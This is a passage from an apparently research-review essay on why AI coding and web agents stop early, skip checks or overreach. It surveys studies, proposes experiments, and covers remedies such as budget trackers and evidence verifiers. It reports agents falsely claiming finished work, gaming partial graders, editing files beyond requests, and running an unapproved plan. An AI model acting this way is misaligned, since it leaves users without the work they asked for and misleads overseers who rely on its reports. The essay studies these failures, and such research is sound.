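Further reasoning can also undo a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found this more often when models had to write an answer than when they chose from a list. *Know When to Stop* (2026) links long, unsuccessful reasoning in a small model to repeated self-reflection that contradicts earlier progress, although harder problems also tend to produce longer reasoning.

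### Is poor training to blame for the harm from length penalties?

Training can remove much more text than this. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simple length penalty that gave no reward to answers of more than 4,000 tokens, even correct ones. After this training, DeepSeek-R1-7B's average answer on five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, a 69% reduction. Its accuracy rose slightly on all five, for example from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME-24 and from 58.2% to 60.5% on a set of Olympiad problems. A model with 1.5 billion weights wrote 77% less and also became more accurate.

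Earlier researchers had lost accuracy with this kind of limit. Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues blame three faults in how the training worked, and changed each of them:

- The limit gave many long attempts a score of zero, which made comparisons among the 16 attempts at each problem erratic. They scaled the scores across a whole batch of problems instead.
- The training algorithm ignores some large updates to a token's probability. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a recheck or a new approach. They loosened the rule so that training could still reinforce these words.
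- Early in training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half of the problems. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40%. They discarded both groups, as Kim and colleagues did for FrogNano.

Before they discarded these groups, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Afterwards, its answers shortened quickly and then grew back towards the limit. Poorly designed training can therefore make a model's answers shorter than its length penalty requires.

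The argument is fairly convincing for these models. With the usual scoring, accuracy on AIME-24 kept falling under the length limit, and the new scoring alone recovered about 3 points at a similar length. But a stronger model with 8 billion weights fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME-24, even with most of the improvements. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model, which left its answers 46% shorter rather than 55%. They also compared each model only with itself before this training, so the same training without a length limit might have raised accuracy further.

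Results on math problems with a single answer can't show whether brevity is harmless for agents. Such a problem contains the information needed to solve it, and a mistake affects only that answer. In the 60-file example, even efficient reasoning about the first search couldn't reveal which 13 files it had missed. *DLER* is good evidence that a length limit needn't damage reasoning, but its models had no searches or tests to skip.

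Short answers can make outside checks more important, because they let a model make many attempts quickly, and a person or program then has to pick out the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model with shortened answers could make 256 attempts at an AIME-24 problem in 85 seconds, and at least one attempt was right on 83% of the problems. The original model needed 221 seconds to reach the same 83% with 16 attempts.

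### Reasoning in place of acting

An agent can also waste effort by imagining what a program would do instead of running it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in about 3,900 attempts by 19 models to fix bugs in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't told whether an attempt had succeeded, scored each one from 0 to 10 for how much it relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models.

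The score doesn't measure how much an agent thinks, so it doesn't show that agents should think less. An agent gets a high score for planning at length without acting, for issuing a chain of actions without waiting for results, or for ending the task because it predicts that its fix will work. In the last case the agent skips a check, which a brevity heuristic might make it do. OpenAI's o1 had a worse average score at low effort than at high effort (2.77 against 2.43), and it fixed fewer bugs (21.0% against 29.1%).

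These results support seeking feedback more than brevity. Even that conclusion is tentative, because a model that understands the software poorly may both speculate more and fail more. Low effort could still cost much less while fixing almost as many bugs. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800, while one run at high effort fixed 29.1% for $1,400.

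Newer work shows why comparisons between models can mislead. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Models that reasoned more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.70. But raising a model's effort setting improved five of the ten, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its steps.

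More actions may help where more reasoning doesn't. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tested agents on rebuilding research code, and GPT-4o scored 8.3% with a fixed procedure and 35.3% when it could choose its own steps. Allowing more reasoning improved results moderately, but allowing more steps helped much more. This benefit may have a limit too. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a study that tested eight models on the same set of bugs that Cuadron and colleagues used and found that accuracy peaked at a moderate number of tokens.

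### Fixing bugs without writing new tests

The best evidence that agents can safely do less comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They compared six models on 500 reported bugs. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for only 2.4% of the bugs and fixed 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. Since GPT-5.2 may simply be a better programmer, they also changed the instructions for four of the models:

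| Model | Added instruction | Bugs fixed, out of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 → 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in bugs fixed is statistically significant. But the range for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is possible. If somebody reviews every fix anyway, halving the input may be worth losing a few fixes.

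The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code without saving a test file, so the experiment doesn't show that checks were unnecessary. The new test files also contained many more lines that print a value than lines that test whether it is right. A printed value helps only if the agent reads it and notices the error.

Extra effort is wasted on tasks that a model would solve without it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the highest effort setting cost about 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest on such tasks, depending on the model. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five effort levels. But according to that paper, such easy tasks can't show whether effort improves accuracy. An agent also can't be sure beforehand that a task will be this easy.

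### When agents do too much

Agents sometimes do more than the user asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file when told to tidy up. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), another model continued 100 real coding sessions as the user and asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited files in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31, though some of these edits changed only comments or documents. Across this and two other scenarios, about seven in ten runs got the lowest possible score for overreach.

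Overreach also appears in ordinary use, although users complain about other problems more often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 cases in real sessions where a user corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of these cases and misreported its own work in 22.6%.

Unnecessary edits can go together with too little checking. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that the code no longer had, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had looked at the project's history in 64% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone and 31% of the runs where it made edits. It had tried to reproduce the bug before any editing in 49% and 30% of those runs,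 respectively.

Instructing agents to check for the bug first didn't stop them from making unnecessary edits. When Sonnet was instructed to reproduce the bug and then fix it, it recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone but left the code alone in only 65.5%, about the same as with no such instruction. GPT-5.4 mini did worse with this prompt. When the prompt also said to make no changes if the bug was absent, Sonnet left the code alone in 80.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%. The agents had apparently treated an edit as necessary for success.

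But the improved prompt also made both models more likely to leave the code alone when somebody had fixed a bug only partly or incorrectly. Sonnet made this mistake in 81% of runs, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, up from 77%. A brief run was right for only one of the two sets of bugs, and the agents often couldn't tell which set they had.

### Which features of the setting matter?

Brevity helps when a person responds immediately. Fried's *Doing More with Less* describes a game in which a model describes one of several pictures and a person picks it out. The same pictures return, so "Winnie the pooh with scarf" can become "Winnie" once both players know which picture it means. Training the model to give short descriptions that led people to the right picture roughly halved their errors, and the pressure to be short made them respond about twice as fast by the fifth round. Compact work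 can also be easier for a person to check. People correctly judged short programs built from reusable tools 87% of the time, compared with 77% for programs written without those tools, and they took less time.

The results can be sorted roughly like this:

| Setting | Feedback available | What an error affects | What more work adds | Result of doing less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture game (Fried) | A response every round | One guess | Mostly redundant words | Faster responses |
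| Mathematics (Long and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | None while reasoning | One answer | Mostly repeated reasoning | Often no loss, but some if every recheck goes |
| Single bugs (Chen and colleagues) | Tests the agent can run | One fix | New information, if the tests are sound | No clear loss |
| Bugs already fixed (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Project history and tests | Working code | New information | More unnecessary edits among agents that looked less |
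| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | None unless the agent opens the files | The whole report | New information | Most defects in unread material missed |

The distinction between new information and repeated reasoning explains much of this pattern, but not all of it. Repeated reasoning sometimes catches errors, which is why stopping every recheck lowered accuracy. New information can also be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) found that only 13% of the tests a model wrote by a simple method were correct when checked against the real fix, and at most 46% were correct with the paper's improved method. Imperfect tests still helped agents overall, but an agent that trusts a bad test may spoil a good fix.

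Too much and too little reasoning can also occur in the same setting. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 general assistant tasks and got 12% of those right. Yet every case classed as too little reasoning was wrong or incomplete. Knowing the type of task wouldn't have been enough to choose the right amount of reasoning.

These features tend to occur together, so it is also hard to tell which matters most. Mathematics problems offer little new information, have no later steps outside the answer, and make every error equally serious. Single bug fixes are nearly as self-contained, so they provide little evidence about early mistakes that spoil hours of later work. The checking condition implies that brevity should become riskier as the loss from an error grows, but none of these experiments varies that loss while keeping the task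 the same.

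## Is a brevity habit the cause, or something else?

An agent that stops early or skips a check may be saving effort out of a brevity habit, but other causes could produce much the same behavior. The agent could be trying to finish before its context window runs out, or it may have learned that work only has to look finished. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to predict how the agent's behavior would differ under each one.

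### A drive to stop early in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The fullest account from everyday use is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in April 2026. Greenblatt had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, work unattended on large, loosely specified projects. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It often stopped just before filling its 200,000-token context window. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, had a milder form of the problem, usually after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The models' excuses for stopping included time limits that didn't exist. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't.

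In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed, because they ran code that the model hadn't changed.

Greenblatt's impressions come from unusually hard tasks, without counts, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded finishing sooner, made it risky to run out of context, or rewarded skipping parts that might visibly fail. Other people have blamed the endings that models learn from human writing, or a shortage of long tasks in training.

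Some users have seen the opposite problem, in which an agent does work that nobody approved. One user left a conversation without approving Opus 4.6's plan to rerun an analysis, and the model went ahead with it. A general drive to save effort can't explain this. Earlier agents gave up too easily, so developers may have trained later ones to keep going.

### A penalty could teach the wrong price

Length, time and cost penalties are the most obvious source of a brevity heuristic, but they could also teach an agent to weigh the tokens a step uses against its benefit, while giving those tokens too much weight. Suppose training gave them ten times the weight the user would. The agent would then treat a 300-token check as if it used 3,000 tokens. It would skip a check that saves 1,000 tokens on average but still run one that saves 7,600, whereas an agent with a brevity heuristic might skip both.

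Zheng and colleagues found that an agent's current score barely affected when it stopped. The agents don't seem to have weighed the decision to stop carefully, though they may have lacked the information to weigh it well.

The kind of penalty also affects which checks an agent avoids. A penalty on tokens would barely discourage a test that runs for an hour and prints one line, but a penalty on time would strongly discourage it. A penalty on tool calls would encourage an agent to bundle several checks into one command. Researchers could offer an agent equally informative checks that differ only in tokens, time or number of calls, and see which ones it avoids. Those choices would be better evidence than the reasons agents give, since some of Greenblatt's agents cited time limits that nobody had set.

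### Avoiding the end of the context window

If an agent stops early because it expects to run out of context, its stopping should depend on how much context it estimates is left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes something close to a test of this. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The company calls this "context anxiety", and instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent it.

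Cognition then enabled a context window of a million tokens but limited the agent to 200,000. The model behaved normally, apparently because it was no longer close to what it treated as its limit. A general brevity habit should have persisted. The same model was also unusually prone to write and run small tests, and it sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself. Cognition reports no figures for any of this, but these behaviors are hard to explain by a preference for using few tokens.

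Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction didn't solve it, so the company had to start a fresh agent with a note about the work so far.

Context avoidance can't be the general explanation. The files in OverclaimBench fit in every model's context window, and GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned its documentation task before any compaction. Opus 4.6 tended to stop with at least 300,000 tokens left in its window. It might have learned to stop after a certain number of tokens when it was trained with smaller windows. If so, it should stop after about the same number whatever the size of its current window.

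The two accounts of Opus 4.5 also disagree. Anthropic found that the tendency to wrap up early "was gone", while Greenblatt often saw the model stop just short of the limit. They used different tasks and harnesses, and neither published counts.

### Rewards for work that looks finished

If a grader tests only part of a task, an agent can earn full marks by doing only that part. This is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the measured target without achieving what the designers wanted. An agent trained with such a grader should skip untested work even when it is quick, and do tested work even when it is lengthy. A brevity habit should make the agent skip lengthy work whether or not the grader tests it.

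Greenblatt's observations mostly fit gaming better than a brevity habit. The skipped parts tended to be hard to check. The final reports often contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks, even though a short admission that something was missing would have used fewer tokens.

Some developers reward unfinished work. *T1* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks so hard that it seldom solved one completely. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it little, so the developers gave credit for each requirement it met. Partial credit alone still favours finishing, but combined with a length penalty it can favour stopping early. Suppose an agent has met 8 of 10 requirements, and finishing the last two would add a length penalty of 0.25. If only complete work counts, finishing raises the reward from 0 to 0.75. If each requirement earns 0.1, finishing lowers the reward from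 0.8 to 0.75.

Some graders do catch unfinished work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines the graders of two agent benchmarks. When researchers altered correct runs so that work was missing or wrong, the graders rejected 252 of 261. The other nine were harmless omissions, because the form already contained the right value. But a run that repeated an action could still earn the full reward, so these graders are more likely to pass a run that does too much than one that does too little. Both benchmarks are fairly easy to grade automatically, unlike most of Greenblatt's tasks.

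There is more direct evidence about false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. That doesn't show that the training failed, because those reviews were tedious rather than impossible, and the rate might have been even higher without the training.

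### When doing and claiming never came apart

Training can produce the same behaviour even with a perfect grader. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

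*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied coin positions in training. Placing the coin at random in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect it anywhere in the level.

An agent trained on easy jobs might always do the work it reports. Training would then reward finishing a job and appearing to finish it equally, and the difference would emerge only when finishing takes much more effort. Smyth and colleagues offer this kind of misgeneralisation as one reading of their results and specification gaming as another. Training records could separate the two, because they would contain some unfinished attempts that earned high rewards if gaming is the cause, and almost none if misgeneralisation is.

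The mismatch hypothesis resembles the brevity hypothesis, since both involve a rule that worked in training and fails elsewhere. They differ in whether the agent learned to use few tokens or to make its work look finished. Asking the agent to make a one-line fix for a customer who likes long reports would help distinguish them. An agent that learned to use few tokens would write a short report, and one that learned to make its work look finished would write a long one.

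### Endings copied from human writing

Stories, bug reports and project write-ups lead towards a conclusion, and a language model is first trained to predict text like this. An agent may stop early because the record of its work has started to read like a finished project. If so, a model should stop early even before reinforcement learning, and adding a concluding passage to the record should make it more likely to stop, even if someone else wrote the passage.

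The wrap-up wording in AutoLab submissions can't show whether a brevity habit made agents stop, because they may have written it after deciding to stop. Researchers could test this by adding a progress note to an unfinished job, in either a neutral or a concluding style, and comparing how often the agent stops. The style of such notes could also matter when agents take over one another's work. Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups often convinced later agents that a project was in better shape than it was.

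Human writing can't fully explain the tendency, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 behaved differently in Anthropic's harness even though both presumably learned from similar kinds of text. Later training must at least strengthen or weaken it.

### Too few long tasks in training

An agent may stop early because it saw few long examples in training, even if it was never rewarded for being brief. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested the effect of longer examples. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 records of a stronger model working at a command line, with no reward or length penalty. Every version used the same records, cut to roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens.

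The four versions attempted each test task eight times and succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times in total. On a task that involved repairing a web scraper, the version trained on the shortest records never recovered after it encountered the bug. It dismissed the bug as acceptable, edited the wrong file or got stuck on something else. The version trained on the longest records solved the task five times, and in four of those it recovered from an error. All the original records were complete, but the shortest cutoff removed the ending of any longer job, so the only endings left in that training set came within about 4,000 tokens.

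This is good evidence that short examples can make an agent give up even when training doesn't penalize effort. But it isn't a clean test of early stopping, because longer cutoffs also meant more training, from 10 hours at the shortest to 51 at the longest, and Dang and colleagues didn't count premature stops across all the tasks. On a text-editing task, the version with the shortest records averaged 28 steps per run, compared with 13 for the version with the next-shortest. Longer records also had a downside. On the web scraper, the version with the longest records often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and either kept correcting it or broke the program.

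If short training tasks are the cause, an agent should stop after roughly as much work as those tasks required. Gemini 3.8 Flash did something like this in SkillHorizon. Liu and colleagues report that when it submitted an unsuccessful final answer, it had left a median of 18.1% of its allowed tool calls unused on the smallest tasks and 96.1% on the largest, which were roughly 16 times the size. An agent that made the same number of calls on both would use 82% of its allowance on the smallest tasks and about 5% on the largest, leaving 95% unused. The match is only rough, because the allowance may not grow exactly in line with task size. A constant chance of stopping at each step could also produce this pattern.

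### Stopping by chance

An agent that wrongly decides to continue can correct the mistake at the next step, but it cannot correct a wrong decision to stop, because the run has ended. Ordinary errors of judgement can therefore look like a bias toward stopping early.

Suppose an agent decides after each action whether it has finished, and is wrong 1% of the time in both directions. If the job has 100 points at which it should continue, it gets past all of them in only 37% of runs (0.99^100), and the other 63% end early. Of the runs that complete the work, only about 1% continue past the end. Someone reading the records would find many early stops and almost no runs that went on too long, even though the agent had no preference for brevity. The share of runs that end early also grows with the length of the job, from 18% with 20 decision points to 99% with 500.

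Telling the agent to be thorough may not solve this. If the instruction halved the error rate to 0.5%, 39% of the 100-point runs would still end early. Greenblatt's agents stopped despite strong instructions, but this is therefore weak evidence against chance.

If agents had a constant chance of stopping by mistake, their stops would be spread evenly over a run, but they mostly stop after handing in work. The chance explanation could still hold if agents consider stopping only when they hand something in. With ten submissions and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping after each, 65% of runs would still end early.

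The other difficulty comes from SkillHorizon, where agents had to confirm to the harness that they wanted to end the task. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of slipping each time, it would wrongly choose to stop and then wrongly confirm only once in 10,000 decisions, so about 1% of runs with 100 decision points would end early. But on the largest tasks, more than a third of runs ended far too early. Independent slips can't plausibly explain that, whereas an agent that had misread the state of its work could make the same mistake twice.

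### Not knowing what to do next

Agents also stop because they can't find a way forward. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended when the agent declared the task finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the action limit. Almost all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, and the main reason they didn't finish was that they never found the route to the required outcome. This suggests that what looks like a drive to stop early was mostly a failure to find that route.

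If inability were the whole explanation, an agent made to continue would gain nothing. Matched runs that kept working on AutoLab and FrontierSWE gained several points, though they may have had better ideas than the runs that stopped. Zheng and colleagues also cite an experiment on another benchmark, Infrathon, in which the harness told agents to keep working after they had declared completion. Scores rose by 7% to 25%, but the experiment covered only three selected runs.

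An agent can also be bad at judging its work. When Anthropic had Claude review applications built by another agent, Claude sometimes found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work anyway. More reviews of the same kind would have helped little.

### The harness

The same model can behave very differently in another harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on finance tasks in Codex. A habit stored in the weights would be present in both harnesses, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Harness text can also give a model a reason to stop early. Greenblatt found that agents used a stated budget as an excuse to do so, and suspected that any hint of urgency had the same effect.

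But the harness can't explain differences between models that used the same one, such as how long each model kept working on AutoLab. The harness probably affects how strongly a model's tendencies show, so an experiment needs to vary both the harness and the model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Dang and colleagues varied the length of training examples but not the price of effort, and Shen and colleagues' web agents likewise varied only in their step limits. A better experiment would vary the price of checking and the length of tasks independently:

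1. Start with one base model and train four versions of it: on short tasks or long tasks, with or without a price on checking. Train several copies of each version, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.
2. Give all of them the same harness, context window and number of training attempts, and a grader that tests the whole task.
3. Remove the price and test every copy on both short and long tasks.

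The invented numbers from the earlier model of checking show what a mismatch would look like. Each step has a 1% chance of error, a check catches four errors in five, and the short and long tasks have 1 and 100 steps:

| Trained on | Price on checking | Success on short tests | Success on long tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | No | 99.8% | 82% |
| Short tasks | Yes | 99.0% | 37% |
| Long tasks | No | 99.8% | 82% |
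| Long tasks | Yes | 99.8% | 82% |

The brevity penalty lowers the success of copies trained on short tasks by less than 1 point on short tests and by 45 points on long ones. It does not harm copies trained on long tasks, because checks were worth the penalty during training. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Under the mismatch hypothesis, the penalty should do serious harm only when the training tasks were short and the test tasks are long.

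Success rates alone wouldn't show that a brevity habit is the cause. Small losses of accuracy at each step add up over a long task, so the same figures could appear if the length penalty had made the model less skilled. Researchers should plant errors at known places and count how often an agent skips a check that would have found one. They should also make some agents run those checks. If skipped checks caused the loss, this should recover most of the 45 points.

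The experiment also needs to count both stopping too early and stopping too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the first as stopping before the required conditions hold, and the second as continuing to reason or call tools after the final answer. Researchers should divide each count by the number of chances to make that error. Otherwise, an unbiased agent will appear to favour stopping, as in the 63% example.

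A few additions would help with the rival explanations. Researchers could change the stated size of the context window without changing the usable size, insert a concluding note, make agents continue after they stop, or swap the harness. They could also train extra copies with a grader that tests only half of each task. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
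| Brevity habit and mismatch | The price leads short-trained copies to skip useful checks, mostly hurting long tests |
| Correct weighing at the wrong price | Copies skip the least valuable checks and run more when the stakes rise |
| Context avoidance | Stops move with the stated window size, whatever the price |
| Partial grading | Copies with the half-task grader skip what it didn't test, cheap or expensive |
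| Goal misgeneralisation | Short-trained copies call unfinished work complete, whatever the price, until training includes cases where such claims fail |
| Imitated endings | All copies, and the base model, stop more often after a concluding note |
| Too few long tasks | Short-trained copies stop early on long tests with or without the price |
| Inability | Extra time and extra checks bring no gain |
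| Chance | Both kinds of error are equally common per opportunity, and asking again removes most early stops |
| Harness | The differences disappear in another harness |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, short-trained copies might stop early in every condition and skip even more checks if checking were penalized. The design can measure both effects. It would also show which kinds of training can produce the behaviour, though not how a large company trained its own model.

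### Choosing the test tasks

The choice of tasks could decide the result in advance, because thorough agents would look good if every task contained a hidden error and brief agents would look good if none did. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, and from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, an approach called *representative design*. Gigerenzer and Goldstein followed it when they used all the German cities above a certain size instead of choosing pairs that suited one rule.

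A representative test for agents would draw tasks at random from the jobs people actually give them, and keep the original wording, tests and files. If an extra search would find an error in 5% of those jobs, it should find one in about 5% of the test tasks. OverclaimBench instead uses tasks chosen to reveal misleading reports. Greenblatt acknowledges that his projects were also far from typical.

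A random sample of real tasks can't show whether length itself makes brevity harmful, because long real jobs also tend to be vaguer, harder to grade and more dependent on specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore needs a second set of long tasks, which researchers build by chaining together the steps that make up the short ones. The chained tasks can isolate the effect of length, while the sampled jobs show how much it matters in practice. If the penalty on checking hurt performance on the chained tasks but made no difference on the real jobs, the mismatch would exist but would explain little of the trouble users have with agents.

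## What makes agents check enough?

A developer can try to make an agent check more without knowing why it skips checks. Most remedies change what the agent sees or when it may stop, not the model's weights. If the cause is a learned habit, these remedies only work around it, and the problem may return in a harness that lacks them. Only further training can change the habit. Any remedy can also lead an agent to check work it reliably gets right, or to run checks that could never have found the error.

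### Telling the agent how much budget is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple remedy on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents could search and open pages, with a separate limit on each. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't told its limits, it averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It tended to stop once it had a plausible answer or seemed to be stuck. The model couldn't adjust to limits it didn't know about, so this isn't clear evidence of a habit of stopping early, though it looks like one.

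The remedy, called Budget Tracker, adds a few lines after each tool result to show how much of each limit the agent has used and how much remains. The opening instructions also recommend what to do at each level of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should try three to five different searches at once and open two or three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should make one narrow search and open at most one page. The experiments don't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of showing the budget.

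With a limit of 100 on each tool, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Tengxiao Liu and colleagues also tried it on other kinds of work. These are the results without and with the tracker:

| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Calls used | Success | Cost per task |
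|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 8.5 → 9.6 | 10.3% → 12.8% | 5.2¢ → 6.8¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.3 → 5.4 | 47.8% → 55.5% | 2.6¢ → 2.7¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.6 → 6.8 | 59.0% → 63.2% | 2.9¢ → 3.0¢ |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 46.0 → 45.7 | 36.8% → 55.4% | 18.5¢ → 18.9¢ |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 53.6 → 55.1 | 63.0% → 70.0% | 21.6¢ → 23.3¢ |

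The agents mostly made about as many calls as before but used them differently. On the web questions, for example, they opened nearly twice as many pages but made only slightly more searches.

The tracker probably produced its large gain on software bugs by warning agents that they were about to run out of calls, which helped them finish in time. Without it, the agents used an average of 46 of their 50 calls, so many must have come close to the limit, and some presumably hit it before submitting a fix. When the limit rose to 70, the gain shrank from 18.6 points to 7.0. Running out of calls is a different problem from skipping checks, and none of these experiments counted checks.

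BATS, a more elaborate system from the same paper, makes checking a separate step. When the agent proposes an answer, the model marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then accepts the answer, keeps working on it or tries another approach, depending partly on the remaining budget. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 15.4% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web questions, and by 1.0 and 1.4 points on the other two sets. But accuracy on BrowseComp rose to 24.6% when the system kept searching after accepting an answer, which suggests the check had approved some wrong answers. The full system cost about $1.10 per question. The plain agent with the same limits cost about 10 cents and got 12.6% right.

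The tracker requires far fewer resources and doesn't change the habit. It adds little risk of empty checks, but agents may use it as an excuse to stop, as Greenblatt's agents did with a stated budget.

### Accepting "done" only with evidence

With a budget display, the agent still decides when to stop. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu (2026) gives that decision to a program. To propose finishing, the agent submits a certificate that lists each part of its answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that connects them. The program compares the certificate with the record of tool calls and with a contract that the agent can't change.

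Suppose the question is how much more a shop sold in March than in February, and the agent answers $1,200. The program goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this record.
2. Look for every required part of the answer, and reject forbidden extras.
3. Confirm that the cited tool results exist and that those calls succeeded.
4. Confirm that the results cover the right shop and the right months.
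5. Confirm that the contract allows this calculation.
6. Repeat the calculation and see whether it gives $1,200.

If anything fails, the program records the reason and the agent has to continue. An answer based on April's sales would fail, however convincing it sounded, because the month is wrong.

Jason Liu first tested this on 48 artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value, adding up figures or comparing two periods. Each task had one version in which the agent had good evidence and eight in which something was wrong, such as a missing answer or a reference to a tool result that didn't exist. Twelve tasks served for development, and the other 36 gave these results:

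| What decides | Faulty work accepted (of 288) | Good work held back (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| An existing critic with quick approval rules | 252 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 |
| The evidence verifier | 0 | 0 |

The verifier's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the faults closely match the requirements it enforces. For example, when Liu removed the check for missing answers, the verifier accepted all 36 cases with a missing answer.

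A second test, on new tasks, is more informative because the agents could keep working after a rejection. The main analysis covers 132 runs with each method, 66 of which began without enough evidence. With the older critic and its usual retry rule, 40 of those 66 runs ended on an unsupported answer, compared with none with the verifier. But properly supported completions across all 132 runs rose only from 92 with the critic to 97 with the verifier, which could be chance.

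Neither method held back any of the 66 runs that began with enough evidence. If all of those finished properly, only about 31 of the other 66 did so under the verifier, compared with 26 under the critic. Most of the false endings therefore seem to have become unfinished runs. That still helps users, because they know the work is unfinished.

The verifier added an average of 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and about a quarter of a cent per run. It added only 0.045 tool calls per run, or about six across all 132 runs, so the agents did almost no extra investigating.

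The program changes only the rule for ending, and its checks are only as good as the contract. In the 60-file example, a contract that required a passing test with the date 25 December could have exposed the missed files. But if the contract had only required that a second search for the usual format code find nothing, it would have accepted the 47 edits. Somebody has to know in advance what would count as evidence, which is much easier for sales figures than for a loosely specified project.

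### Feature lists and separate evaluators

When nobody has written a contract, the harness can have agents write one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) introduced such a design, and two Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson, describe it in detail in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026). An agent first turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a file of features, each with steps for testing it and a flag marking it as not yet passed.

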